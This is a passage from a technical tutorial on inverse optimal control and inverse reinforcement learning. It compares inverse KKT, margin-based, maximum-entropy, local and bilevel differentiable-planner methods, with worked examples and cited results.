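The objection is much weaker when the data come from a machine's own log. Keshavarz and colleagues recorded 100 steps of a simulated controller that solved a long planning problem at every step, and fitted a cost for a much simpler controller that plans only one step ahead. Over 1,000 steps, the simple controller's average cost was 173.4, compared with 173.0 for the original. In this setting the states and controls are exact, the one-step problem is convex, and the fitted weights don't have to be the true ones. With hundreds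 of parameters and clean demonstrations, as in the box-sliding task, inverse KKT may also be the only method that finishes in reasonable time.

Inverse KKT still gives a good first guess for a slower method when the recordings are noisy. Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger recommend starting their solver from the average of the demonstrations and the inverse KKT weights at that average. If the person repeats the same movement many times, averaging before fitting removes much of the bias. In the example with the light, averaging 25 readings for each position of the light cuts the noise variance to 0.01, and the estimate of θ rises from 0.6 to 0.98. Averaging works only if the repetitions scatter around a single optimal movement, so it fails when some reaches go round one side of the jug and some go round the other.

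A small residual does not guarantee a close prediction, so whatever the source of the data, the analyst should solve the planning problem at least once with the fitted weights and compare the result with the recordings. According to Bečanović and colleagues, studies that use inverse KKT rarely do this.

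## Fitting by comparison with other behaviour

Inverse KKT uses only the gradients at the demonstration. The methods in this section run a planner to generate other behaviour and compare the cost of that behaviour with the cost of the demonstration. If the demonstration is optimal under some weights, nothing the planner finds can have a lower cost under those weights. This comparison usually takes much more computation, but it tests optimality itself instead of a local condition.

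### Why the fit is convex

The quantity to reduce is the demonstration's excess cost,

G(w) = w·φ(demo) − V(w), where V(w) is, as before, the lowest cost of any permitted trajectory under w.

G is never negative, because the demonstration is itself a permitted trajectory, and it is zero exactly when the demonstration is optimal. It is also convex in w because V, a minimum of linear functions, is concave. To check the concavity, take any two sets of weights, a and b, and a blend m = sa + (1 − s)b with s between 0 and 1. Let τ be the cheapest trajectory under m. Then

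V(m) = s a·φ(τ) + (1 − s) b·φ(τ) ≥ sV(a) + (1 − s)V(b),

because τ can't cost less than the minimum under a or the minimum under b.

This holds even when the planning problem is non-convex, but V(w) must be the global minimum, and a planner that returns a path around the wrong side of the jug hasn't found it. The cost must also be linear in the weights, and a neural network's output generally isn't linear in its weights.

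A single planning run also gives a direction for improving the weights, without any need to differentiate the planner. If τ* is the lowest-cost trajectory under w, then φ(demo) − φ(τ*) is a subgradient of G at w, the slope of a plane that touches G at w and never rises above it.

Suppose the person reaching for the cup now has three options:

| Reach | Effort | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 3 |
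| Medium | 3 | 2 |
| Fast | 6 | 1 |

The person chooses the medium reach. Its cost is no higher than that of the slow reach if w₂ ≥ w₁, and no higher than that of the fast reach if w₂ ≤ 3w₁. If the weights sum to one, the excess cost falls linearly until w₁ reaches 1/4, stays at zero until w₁ = 1/2, and then rises. The excess cost is convex, but any ratio w₂/w₁ between 1 and 3 minimises it, and so does setting both weights to zero. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose among these solutions.

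### Making the demonstration win clearly

Ng and Russell's answer in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* was to prefer rewards under which the observed behaviour beats its rivals by a lot. Suppose the observed policy takes action a₁ in every state (the labels can differ from state to state). Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, Pₐ the matrix under some other action a, R the list of rewards by state, and γ the discount factor. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out, the policy is optimal if and only if

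(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the total discounted reward that the policy earns from each state. The condition therefore means that taking action a once and then returning to the policy never increases that total. It is linear in R, and R = 0 always satisfies it.

To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell sum the advantage of the observed action over the next best one across all states. They then use a linear program to maximise this sum minus λ times the total size of the rewards, with an upper limit on each reward. Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a threshold for λ above which the program returns a reward of zero in every state. Ng and Russell recommend a value just below this threshold, which gives the simplest reward that still distinguishes between policies.

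Their first test used a grid of 5 by 5 squares. An agent walked from the lower-left corner to the upper-right one, the only square with a reward, and 30 per cent of its moves went in a random direction. The agent had four actions to choose from in each square, so the 25 unknown rewards must satisfy 75 inequalities for its behaviour to be optimal. The GitHub user Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, repeated the test and obtained a reward close to the true one.

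When the observer has recordings instead of a full policy, the program compares the demonstrator with a growing list of policies π₁, π₂, …. Written with costs, it is

maximise Σᵢ p(w·φ(πᵢ) − w·φ(demo)) with every weight between −1 and 1,

where φ(π) stands for the average feature totals of a policy, p(x) = x when x is positive, and p(x) = 2x when x is negative. The doubling penalises weights under which the demonstrator loses. After each solution, a planner finds the best policy for the new weights, and that policy joins the list. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call this algorithm an important first step, though not a very practical one.

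Maximising a sum has a weakness, because a large win over one alternative can make up for no win over another. With the slow and fast reaches on the list, for example, the program returns w = (1, 1). The medium reach then beats the fast one by 2 but only ties with the slow one, so a planner using these weights might well reach slowly.

### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the smallest margin by which the demonstrator's behaviour beats the alternatives, instead of the sum of the margins. They also change the goal from recovering the weights to performing as well as the demonstrator. Two policies with the same average feature totals have the same expected cost under every weighted sum of those features, so a learner who matches the demonstrator's totals performs equally well without knowing the weights.

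Their algorithm repeats four steps, starting from an arbitrary policy:

1. Find weights of length at most one under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t. In symbols, maximise t subject to w·φ(πⱼ) − w·φ(demo) ≥ t for every j.
2. Stop if t is no larger than a tolerance ε.
3. Otherwise, plan with these weights to get a new policy.
4. Compute its average feature totals, add it to the list and go back to step 1.

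Step 1 is a quadratic program, the same one that a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points. Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic program. It keeps a running point in feature space, a blend of the totals found so far, and uses the difference between that point and the demonstrator's totals as the next weights. After each planning run, it moves the point along the line towards the new policy's totals, stopping where it is closest to the demonstrator's.

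If this version starts from the slow reach, its totals are (2, 3), while the demonstrator's are (3, 2). Subtracting the demonstrator's totals gives cost weights of (−1, 1), which reward effort, so the planner returns the fast reach. The point nearest the demonstrator's totals on the line between slow and fast is (3.2, 2.4), which corresponds to reaching slowly 70 per cent of the time and fast 30 per cent. Subtracting the demonstrator's totals from this point gives new weights of (0.2, 0.4). The medium reach has the lowest cost under these weights, so the third policy matches the demonstrator exactly.

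An analyst who had set ε = 0.5 would have stopped one round earlier, because the blend is only 0.45 away from the demonstrator. The output would then be a mixture of policies, in which a weighted coin toss before each reach selects slow or fast. This planner never makes the reach that the person made, but it still satisfies Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, if the totals are within ε of the demonstrator's, the expected costs differ by at most ε for any weights of length at most one. Because the guarantee concerns averages, it is good for a robot that sorts thousands of parcels, but much weaker for a driver who must choose a side of an obstacle in a way that other drivers expect.

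Abbeel and Ng also let the designer inspect the policies on the list and choose one. At least one of them performs within ε of the demonstrator under the true weights, and with k features the designer needs to examine at most k + 1. If the true reward is only approximately linear in the features, the loss in performance grows in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to k/ε², and that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. These bounds are very conservative. One of their experiments used a 128 by 128 grid, divided into 64 blocks that served as the features, with a discount factor of 0.99. To guarantee a loss below 5 per cent of the largest possible total, with 95 per cent probability, the formula gives about 400,000 demonstrations.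 In the experiment, the learner came close to the expert after a handful of demonstrations, far fewer than direct copying needed.

In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection. For the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the collision feature was 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the learned policy. For the "nice" style, it was 0 and 0.0001. The fitted weights mostly made sense, with a reward for collisions in the nasty style and a penalty in the nice one. But the nice style's weights for the middle and left lanes were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077, even though the driver preferred the middle lane to the left.

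Apprenticeship learning does not require choosing at random among several policies. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming*, formulate the task as a single linear program that produces one stationary policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions in each state. In their experiments, this method ran up to a hundred times faster than existing ones.

### Demanding a larger margin over worse mistakes

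Abbeel and Ng treat every alternative alike, whether it nearly coincides with the demonstration or drives into a lake. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, ask for a margin that depends on how different the alternative is. The analyst supplies a loss L(τ), which is zero for the demonstration and grows with the difference. For a route on a map, it might count the squares that the route visits and the demonstration doesn't. The weights then minimise

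(λ/2)‖w‖² + w·φ(demo) − min over τ of [w·φ(τ) − L(τ)],

averaged over the demonstrations. Without L and the first term, this would be the excess cost. The loss does not depend on w, so the convexity proof still works, with a constant added to each linear function. Setting every weight to zero no longer gives a perfect score, because it leaves the largest possible loss.

The minimisation inside the formula is the loss-augmented planner. It makes alternatives look cheaper the more they differ from the demonstration, so the weights have to make bad alternatives expensive enough to lose anyway. If the loss is a sum over squares, the analyst can subtract it from the cost of each square and run an ordinary route planner. Dynamic programming works directly, and the A* search algorithm works too if the reduced costs stay non-negative. If τ* is the route it finds, the update is

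w ← w − α[λw + φ(demo) − φ(τ*)],

with a step size α that shrinks over time. The analyst resets any negative weight to zero if the cost must be non-negative.

With w = (1, 1) and a loss of 1 for both alternatives, the costs of the three reaches in the planner are now 4 for slow, 5 for medium and 6 for fast, so it returns the slow reach. The slow reach takes less effort and more time than the demonstration, so the update lowers the weight on effort and raises the weight on time. If λ is small, the steps lead towards w = (1, 2). These are the shortest weights that satisfy both margins, and their ratio is the same as the one Abbeel and Ng's method gives.

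Raising the loss for the fast reach from 1 to 3 changes the answer to (2, 3), so the inferred ratio falls from 2 to 1.5 although the person did nothing different. Both ratios explain the demonstration perfectly. The difference is harmless if the goal is a planner that stays well away from bad routes, but someone studying the person should not draw strong conclusions from a ratio that depends on the analyst's loss function.

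Ratliff and colleagues first wrote the problem as a quadratic program, which becomes too large on big maps. The subgradient method needs only the planner. They demonstrated it on route planning for outdoor robots, where a designer can often see which route is right but can't easily write down costs that produce it. Each training example has its own transition probabilities, features and loss (Oh, *Robot Learning*), so demonstrations on several maps can contribute to one set of weights. *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) later extended the approach to a wider family of prediction problems, with updates after each example as well as after a whole batch.

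### Treating departures from the optimum as noise

People rarely repeat a movement exactly. If someone makes 60 medium reaches, 30 slow ones and 10 fast ones, no single ratio of weights makes all three strictly best. The maximum-entropy model, which dates from 2008, gives every trajectory some probability:

P(τ) = exp(−w·φ(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(−w·φ(τ)) over all trajectories.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this model to resolve the ambiguity in feature matching. Many distributions over trajectories match the demonstrator's average feature totals, and the model is the one with the greatest entropy, or the most spread out. Its form follows from maximising −Σ P log P subject to those totals. Setting the derivative to zero makes log P(τ) equal to a constant minus w·φ(τ), where the weights w are the multipliers on the matching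 constraints.

Fitting means choosing the weights that make the recordings most probable. The average negative log-likelihood is w·φ̄ + log Z(w), where φ̄ is the demonstrator's average feature total. Its gradient is

φ̄ − E[φ(τ)],

the demonstrated features minus the features that the model expects. Gradient descent therefore lowers the weight on any feature that the demonstrator has more of than the model predicts. It stops when the two agree, so the fitted model inherits Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about expected cost.

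Convexity follows from the second derivatives of log Z(w), which are the covariances of the features under the model. The curvature along any direction v in weight space is therefore the variance of v·φ(τ), which can't be negative. It is zero only if v·φ(τ) is the same for every trajectory, as with the total distance of 10 cm in the two-move example. In that case, no data can determine the weights along v.

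This likelihood is closely related to the excess cost. Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is at least the largest exponent and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of terms. So log Z(w) exceeds −V(w) by at most the logarithm of the number of trajectories. The maximum-entropy fit minimises a smoothed excess cost that depends on near-optimal alternatives as well as the best one.

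The smoothing gives the size of the weights a meaning. In the three-reach example, the log-ratio of two frequencies equals the difference in cost:

| Slow, medium, fast (out of 100) | Fitted weights | Ratio w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 60, 20 | 1.10, 2.20 | 2.0 |
| 10, 80, 10 | 2.08, 4.16 | 2.0 |
| 30, 60, 10 | 1.24, 1.94 | 1.6 |
| 0, 100, 0 | grow without limit | not determined |

The weights are larger when the person is more consistent. The mix of mistakes also helps to determine their ratio, but a method that uses only the best reach can't use this information. In the last row, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, for any ratio strictly between 1 and 3. A small penalty on the squared length of the weights keeps them finite, and as the penalty shrinks, the ratio tends to 2, the maximum-margin answer.

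The probabilities depend on the number of alternatives as well as their costs. If there are ten ways past the jug on the left and one on the right, all of equal cost, the model gives a left-hand reach a probability of 91 per cent, even if the person sees only one way on each side. Transport researchers have the same difficulty with overlapping routes. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) write in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that, under stated assumptions, recursive logit models use the same equations as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and that the independent random terms in these models limit how they can represent travellers substituting one route for another. They also warn that a reward which reproduces current routes may not predict what drivers do after a toll or a road closure.

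Economists had reached these equations from another starting point. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person always picks the best option, but the value of each option includes a random bonus that the person knows and the analyst doesn't. Kang proves that if the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as under maximum entropy. An analyst therefore can't tell from recordings alone whether someone is imprecise or has reasons the analyst doesn't know about.

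A backward pass and a forward pass can compute the expected features without listing every trajectory. With deterministic dynamics, the backward pass computes a separate Z for each state and time step by summing, over all actions, exp(−step cost) times the Z of the next state. These values give the probability of each action, which the forward pass uses to compute the expected number of visits to each state and, from those, the expected features. This works well on a road network, but an arm with four joints has eight state dimensions, and a grid with just ten values per dimension has 100 million cells.

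### A local version for continuous motion

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid the grid by approximating the cost only around the demonstration. Let u be the list of all the recorded controls, and treat the total cost as a function of u, since the dynamics determine the states. Let g be its gradient at the demonstration, H its matrix of second derivatives and d the number of entries in u. Replacing the cost by a quadratic turns the sum in Z, here an integral over all control sequences, into a Gaussian integral with a known answer. The log-likelihood becomes

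log P(u) ≈ −½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π.

The quantity ½gᵀH⁻¹g is how much the agent could reduce its cost by moving to the bottom of the fitted quadratic bowl. This is the excess cost again, measured only against nearby alternatives. The determinant term favours weights that make the bowl steep, so that small departures from the demonstration would have raised the cost substantially.

For linear features, the fit is also convex wherever H is positive definite. Both g and H are weighted sums of the features' own derivatives, so the cost at any given point in the bowl is linear in w. The saving is the negative of the minimum of these linear functions, so it is convex by the argument at the start of this section. The −log det H term is also convex.

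These two terms also correct the bias towards flat costs that noise caused in inverse KKT, because the formula divides the slope by the curvature and adds a reward for steepness. In the example of the hand and the light, if both weights are free, the estimate converges to their true ratio at any noise level, because the overall size of the weights adjusts to the noise. The correction may be only partial for a whole recorded trajectory, because its errors seldom have the pattern that the model assumes.

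The demonstration need not be the best trajectory overall, because the method compares it only with nearby trajectories. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. A global method distorts the weights to account for the poor route, while the local method learns only from the turns.

They tested this on a navigation task whose reward had one peak surrounded by four pits. The features were 25 bump-shaped functions and the squared size of each action. Some demonstrations were globally optimal, and others came from a local search with a random start. They repeated each test eight times and evaluated the learned rewards on optimal paths from 32 new starting points. The local method converged to the correct policy with both kinds of demonstration. Standard maximum entropy did not converge to it with the locally optimal demonstrations,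 no matter how many were used, although part of its error came from the grid it used. On simulated arms, the grid became too large beyond two joints.

They also recorded people driving in a simulator, with sixteen 13-second examples of each style, and fitted a nonlinear version of the reward. For the aggressive style, the learned driver averaged 158.1 km/h and the person 158.2. For the tailgating style, the learned driver averaged 97.5 km/h, 15 per cent slower than the person's 115.3. Levine and Koltun call the results similar to the demonstrations, which seems generous for the tailgating style.

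The local approach discards evidence that someone's choice of route may give about their cost. Someone who goes round the jug on the longer side, for example, may dislike reaching across their own body. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that global methods learn more from each demonstration when the demonstrations are globally optimal. The local approach also needs features with derivatives, which rules out a feature that jumps from 0 to 1 at a collision.

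The fit can also run into numerical trouble, because for some weights the demonstration lies on a ridge of the cost instead of in a bowl, and the logarithm of the determinant may then be undefined. Levine and Koltun add a dummy feature that has zero slope and curves upwards in every direction. They double its weight until every demonstration lies in a bowl, then gradually reduce it to zero during the fit. Each evaluation takes time proportional to the cube of the trajectory's length, or to the length itself if they linearize the dynamics around the demonstration.

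### Random outcomes and the amount of data

The convexity proof for maximum entropy assumed that actions determine what happens next. When chance also affects the outcome, the likelihood and the excess cost can differ. For example, a driver may choose a road that is usually clear and meet a traffic jam. The likelihood depends only on the driver's choices, while the excess cost also includes the time lost in the jam. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the difference is exactly the amount by which chance raises or lowers the cost relative to its expected value. This amount averages to zero over the population of trips, but not over a finite set of recordings.

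They prove that the likelihood is then non-convex in general. The alternative, which they call min-max inverse reinforcement learning, stays convex. Written with costs, it minimises

w·φ̄ − min over policies π of [w·φ(π) − βH(π)],

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and β sets how much randomness the model expects. The entropy does not depend on w, so this is one more minimum of linear functions with constants added. With deterministic dynamics, the two fits are equivalent.

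For linear rewards, they also improve the known bounds on how fast this fit learns. Earlier bounds on the excess error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the demonstrator's. Quadrupling the demonstrations therefore cuts the bound to a quarter instead of a half. If no weights reproduce the demonstrator exactly, the bound applies to the error beyond that of the best available weights. The result doesn't require the demonstrations to cover every state.

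The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, so the error falls as 1/√n, the usual rate for estimating an average. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for deterministic problems in which some weights reproduce the demonstrator, no method can improve on this rate from the same recordings by more than logarithmic factors.

These results scale the error in the estimated weights by the curvature of the fitting objective, so errors count for little in directions where the objective is nearly flat. If every reach in the data takes about the same time, the theorem can hold while the estimated weight on time is badly wrong. The bound on performance also improves more slowly than the 1/n rate suggests. When the model is right, the difference in expected cost is at most proportional to the square root of the divergence, so this bound again shrinks as 1/√n.

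### What each method needs and how it fails

| Method | Needs in each round | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | The best policy for the current weights | All weights are zero, or new policies keep beating the demonstrator |
| Feature matching | The best policy and its average features | The margin stays above the tolerance |
| Maximum margin planning | The best trajectory after subtracting the loss | Excess cost stays high on some demonstrations |
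| Maximum entropy | Expected features over all trajectories | Weights keep growing |
| Local approximation | First and second derivatives at the demonstration | The dummy feature's weight won't return to zero |

The first three methods can use any planner that finds the global optimum, so they suit problems where such a planner already exists, such as route finding. Maximum entropy needs a whole distribution, which is practical for small discrete problems and for linear systems with quadratic costs. The local approximation needs no planner during the fit and is the natural choice for smooth, high-dimensional motion, but the result still has to be tested with a planner. Under the fitted weights, the planner may pass the jug on the opposite side from the demonstration, and the fit would not reveal this.

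A persistent excess cost is harder to interpret. A feature may be missing, the person may be inconsistent, or the demonstration may be unsupported, in which case no non-negative, non-zero weights bring the excess to zero. Plotting the excess for each demonstration can help separate these causes, since a few large values suggest careless recordings and similar values throughout suggest a missing feature. A negative excess cost means that either the planner has missed the global minimum or the recorded trajectory breaks a constraint imposed on the planner.

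## Fitting by differentiating through the planner

A plan can have almost the same cost as the demonstration even when the planned hand passes several centimetres from the recorded one, because the cost changes slowly near its minimum. Someone who wants to predict where a hand will be, or to make a robot move like a person, may therefore prefer to compare the trajectories directly. They pick weights, run the planner, measure the distance between the plan and the recording, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

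### The bilevel problem

Write x for a whole trajectory, with all its states and controls in one long list. The task is then to

minimise L(w) = ½‖x*(w) − x_demo‖² over w, where x*(w) solves the planning problem under w.

Fitting the weights is a bilevel problem, because judging any set of weights requires solving the planner's own optimisation. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) traces this form to Stackelberg's 1934 work on a leader who moves first and a follower who responds. Here the leader is the analyst, who sets the weights, and the follower is the planner, which optimises its plan under them.

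With several demonstrations, the analyst adds up their losses. Each demonstration has its own planning problem, with its own start and goal, but they all share the same weights. The analyst must also choose what the distance compares. Johnson and colleagues compare states and controls together, which means adding squared positions to squared control inputs, while Bečanović and colleagues compare only joint angles. If no weights reproduce the recording exactly, this choice affects the inferred weights.

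Matching predicted positions avoids the bias that noise causes in inverse KKT, which is the main advantage of this method. Its main drawback is the computation needed to plan again for every candidate.

### Searching without derivatives

The 2010 method from Mombaur's group treats the planner as a black box. As Johnson and colleagues describe it, an upper level proposes weights, a lower level solves the planning problem, and the upper level uses the distance between the solution and the demonstration to choose its next proposal. The upper level needs no derivatives. In their comparison, Johnson and colleagues used the Nelder-Mead algorithm for it, which keeps one more candidate than there are weights and repeatedly tries to replace the worst. On average, the method solved 129 planning problems for the linear regulator, 133 for the unicycle and 71 for the elastic rod, which had only three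 unknown weights. Each problem took between one and four seconds.

Planning takes more computation when the planner can get stuck in a local optimum. Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021) simulated a two-legged walker with a torso in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*. They ran each planning problem 15 times from slightly different starting guesses and kept the best result. At 15 runs per set of weights, a search that tried 130 sets would need almost 2,000 solver runs.

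A black-box search still suits problems with three or four weights and a fast planner. It works with any planner, including commercial software, and with discontinuous features, such as a count of collisions. It becomes impractical with many weights, as the 4,900 rounds of the box-sliding task showed.

Knowing how the fitting error changes with each weight would help, and the analyst could estimate this by changing one weight at a time and planning again. With five weights, that takes six planning runs per step, and each run must be accurate enough that small differences between plans reflect the change in weight rather than planner error. Differentiating through the planner gives the same slopes from a single plan.

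### The derivative of a plan

An unconstrained plan satisfies g(x, w) = 0, where g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the trajectory. If the weights change slightly, the plan has to move so that g stays at zero. By the chain rule,

(∂g/∂x)(dx/dw) + ∂g/∂w = 0, so dx/dw = −(∂g/∂x)⁻¹ ∂g/∂w.

This derivative is valid if g is smooth and the matrix ∂g/∂x is invertible. By the implicit function theorem, each nearby w then has exactly one solution close to the current plan, and that solution changes smoothly with w.

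When the cost is a weighted sum of features, ∂g/∂x is H, the matrix of the cost's second derivatives, and ∂g/∂w is A, whose columns are the feature gradients. Inverse KKT also uses A but evaluates it at the recording. Here we evaluate it at the plan, which contains no measurement error, so noise enters only through the distance between the plan and the recording.

Take the hand and the light again, with the light at y = 2 and a recorded hand position of 1. The cost is θx² + (x − 2)², so

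g = 2(1 + θ)x − 4, ∂g/∂x = 2(1 + θ), ∂g/∂θ = 2x, and dx/dθ = −x/(1 + θ).

At θ = 0 the planner puts the hand at the light, x = 2, and dx/dθ = −2. The slope of the loss ½(x − 1)² is (x − 1) dx/dθ = 1 × (−2) = −2, so a gradient step of size 0.25 raises θ to 0.5. There the plan is x = 1.33 and the slope of the loss is −0.30, so the next step raises θ to about 0.57. The true answer is θ = 1, where the plan matches the recording.

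Gradient descent approaches θ = 1 slowly and needs about fifty steps to come within 0.01. The Gauss-Newton method uses the same derivative to approximate the plan as a linear function of θ, then moves to the θ at which this approximation matches the recorded position. Starting from θ = 0, its first four steps give 0.5, 0.875, 0.992 and 0.99997. Both methods need one plan and one derivative per step.

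### A convex planner with a non-convex loss

Planning in this example is as easy as it gets, since the cost is a bowl for every θ ≥ 0. The fitting problem is nevertheless non-convex. Substituting x = 2/(1 + θ) gives

L(θ) = ½((1 − θ)/(1 + θ))².

The loss is 0.5 at θ = 0, falls to zero at θ = 1, and then rises back towards 0.5 without reaching it. Beyond θ = 2 it is concave. At θ = 9 its slope is only 0.016, so a gradient step of size 0.25 changes θ by 0.004. A Gauss-Newton step from the same point is far too long and lands at θ = −31, so in practice the method needs a limit on step length.

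The normalisation is partly responsible for the non-convexity. If the weights w₁ and w₂ sum to one, the plan is x = 2w₂, which is linear in w₂, and the loss is convex. As with the noise bias, this result holds only because the two features have the same curvature.

So far the loss has had only one minimum, but with two coordinates it can have more. Suppose the cost of a pose (a, b) is θ(a² + 100b²) + (a − 1)² + (b − 1)², which is again a bowl for every θ ≥ 0. The planner returns a = 1/(1 + θ) and b = 1/(1 + 100θ). If the recorded pose is (0.3, 0.75), no θ fits it exactly, and the loss has one local minimum of 0.243 near θ = 0.004 and another of 0.278 near θ = 2.2. Between them it rises to about 0.40. With small steps, a search that starts at θ = 0 finds the better fit, while one that starts at θ = 1 ends at the worse one. Running the fit from several starting weights is therefore worthwhile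 even if the planner never fails.

### Constraints, and one linear solve per gradient

With dynamics and other equality constraints, the multipliers λ move along with the plan. Let the columns of C be the constraint gradients, as in inverse KKT, and let H now include the curvature of the constraints as well, each multiplied by its λ. A small change dw in the weights then produces changes dx and dλ that satisfy

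H dx + C dλ = −A dw
Cᵀ dx = 0.

The first line keeps the KKT equation true, and the second keeps the plan on the constraints. Together they form a linear system whose square matrix K is the KKT matrix. *Revisiting Implicit Differentiation for Learning Problems in Optimal Control* (Xu, Molloy and Gould, 2023) also allows the dynamics and constraints to contain unknown parameters, such as a mass or a thrust limit. These parameters add terms to the right-hand sides but leave K unchanged.

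Solving this system for each weight in turn would give the whole derivative dx/dw, but we need only the slope of one number, the loss. The adjoint trick reverses the order of the multiplication:

1. Solve K(q, r) = (x* − x_demo, 0) for two vectors, q and r.
2. For each weight wᵢ, the slope of the loss is −q·∇φᵢ(x*).

Each demonstration requires one linear solve, regardless of the number of weights, and each extra weight adds only a dot product. If the matrix is not symmetric, step 1 uses its transpose. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) presents the calculation with the transpose.

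The two-move example is small enough to do by hand. The recorded moves are 7 and 3 cm. With weights of 1 on effort and 1 on remaining distance, the planner moves 6.67 cm and then 3.33 cm, so the difference from the recording is (−0.33, 0.33). The matrix H has 4 and 2 on its diagonal, and the constraint requires q₁ + q₂ = 0. Step 1 therefore gives

4q₁ + r = −0.33 and 2q₂ + r = 0.33, so q = (−0.11, 0.11).

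The feature gradients at the plan are (13.33, 6.67) for effort and (−6.67, 0) for remaining distance, so the slopes are 0.74 and −0.74. The fit should therefore lower the weight on effort and raise the one on remaining distance, which is the right direction, since the recording implies a ratio of 4/3. Raising both weights equally would change the loss by 0.74 − 0.74 = 0, because rescaling the weights doesn't change the plan.

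### What the derivative requires

The theorem requires second derivatives of the features and the dynamics, an invertible matrix K, and a set of active limits that stays the same when the weights change slightly. A local minimum is enough. The derivative then describes how that minimum moves as the weights change, so it is useless if the planner jumps to another minimum at the next step.

K is invertible if the constraint gradients are linearly independent and the cost curves upwards in every direction that the constraints permit. H itself need not be invertible. If all the weight in the two-move example is on remaining distance, for instance, H has a row of zeros for the second move, but K is still invertible because the total of 10 cm fixes that move. Xu and colleagues use a faster formula that does need an invertible H. When H is singular, as it was in their quadrotor test, they add a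 tiny positive number to its diagonal.

The formula also assumes that the planner has converged. If it stops at x = 1.9 instead of 2 in the example with the light, the calculated slope of the loss is −1.71 instead of −2. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* describes its gradients as approximate for this reason and because its solver adds damping to the linear system. Differentiating through every iteration of the planner's solver instead gives the slope of whatever the solver returned, but Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TurboMPC* that this can be slow and take a lot of memory.

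### How the structure of a trajectory keeps the solve cheap

A trajectory of 1,000 steps with 50 states and 10 controls contains about 60,000 unknowns, and the time for a general linear solve grows with the cube of that number. However, nearly all the entries of K are zero. The cost at each step depends only on the state and action at that step, so H consists of small separate blocks along its diagonal. The dynamics connect each step only to the next, so the constraint gradients form a narrow band. A solver can therefore work through the blocks from one end of the movement to the other in time proportional to the number of steps.

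Researchers have found several ways to make this saving. Amos and colleagues developed one in 2018 for model predictive control, in which a controller plans ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Xu and colleagues explain that this method starts from the linear-quadratic regulator. The Riccati recursion solves the regulator's KKT equations efficiently, and the equations for the derivative have the same form, so computing the derivative amounts to solving a second regulator. For a nonlinear arm, the method differentiates a regulator that approximates the problem around the plan. This requires third-order derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

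Jin and colleagues derived a similar method in 2020 from Pontryagin's minimum principle, whose costate conditions Johnson and colleagues use for their residuals. Differentiating these conditions also yields an auxiliary regulator, but without the third-order terms. Jin and colleagues called the approach Pontryagin differentiable programming and claimed that the earlier method's running time grows with the square of the number of steps. Xu and colleagues reject this claim and say that the two approaches differ only superficially for linear-quadratic problems.

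Xu and colleagues skip the auxiliary regulator. They eliminate the multipliers from the linear system, which leaves small blocks that a computer can process in parallel, and then apply the adjoint trick. On four simulated tasks (a cart with a pole, a quadrotor, a two-joint arm and a rocket landing), their method was about twice as fast as Jin and colleagues'. In a larger artificial test with up to 10,000 parameters, the adjoint trick made computing time grow an order of magnitude more slowly with the number of parameters.

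Accuracy mattered more than speed once the tasks included limits on states and controls. The version of Jin and colleagues' method that handles such limits failed to reduce the distance to the demonstration, while Xu and colleagues' method reduced it steadily. All the trials started from the true parameters plus some noise, so they show that the gradients are good near those parameters but provide less evidence about searches that start far away.

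Jin and colleagues suspected that the failure came from limits becoming active or inactive between steps. Xu and colleagues saw the same switching in their own runs, which still converged, and blamed the particular regulator solver. Their explanation has better support, since only the solver differed.

### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work aims to speed up the computation of both the plan and its derivative. Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *A Gauss-Newton-Induced Structure-Exploiting Algorithm for Differentiable Optimal Control*, found that two matrix factorisations take about 90 per cent of the time needed to compute the derivative. They replace H with an approximation built from first derivatives, which allows a factorisation with half as many operations. They report an average speed-up of 180 per cent over their baseline.

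The approximation assumes that the cost is a sum of squares and that every term is close to zero at the optimum. This suits a car that follows a reference path closely, but it suits inverse optimal control less well because competing features seldom all end up near zero. In the example of the hand and the light, both distances are 1 at the best position. The approximation is exact there only because those distances are linear in x, whereas joint torque is not linear in an arm's pose.

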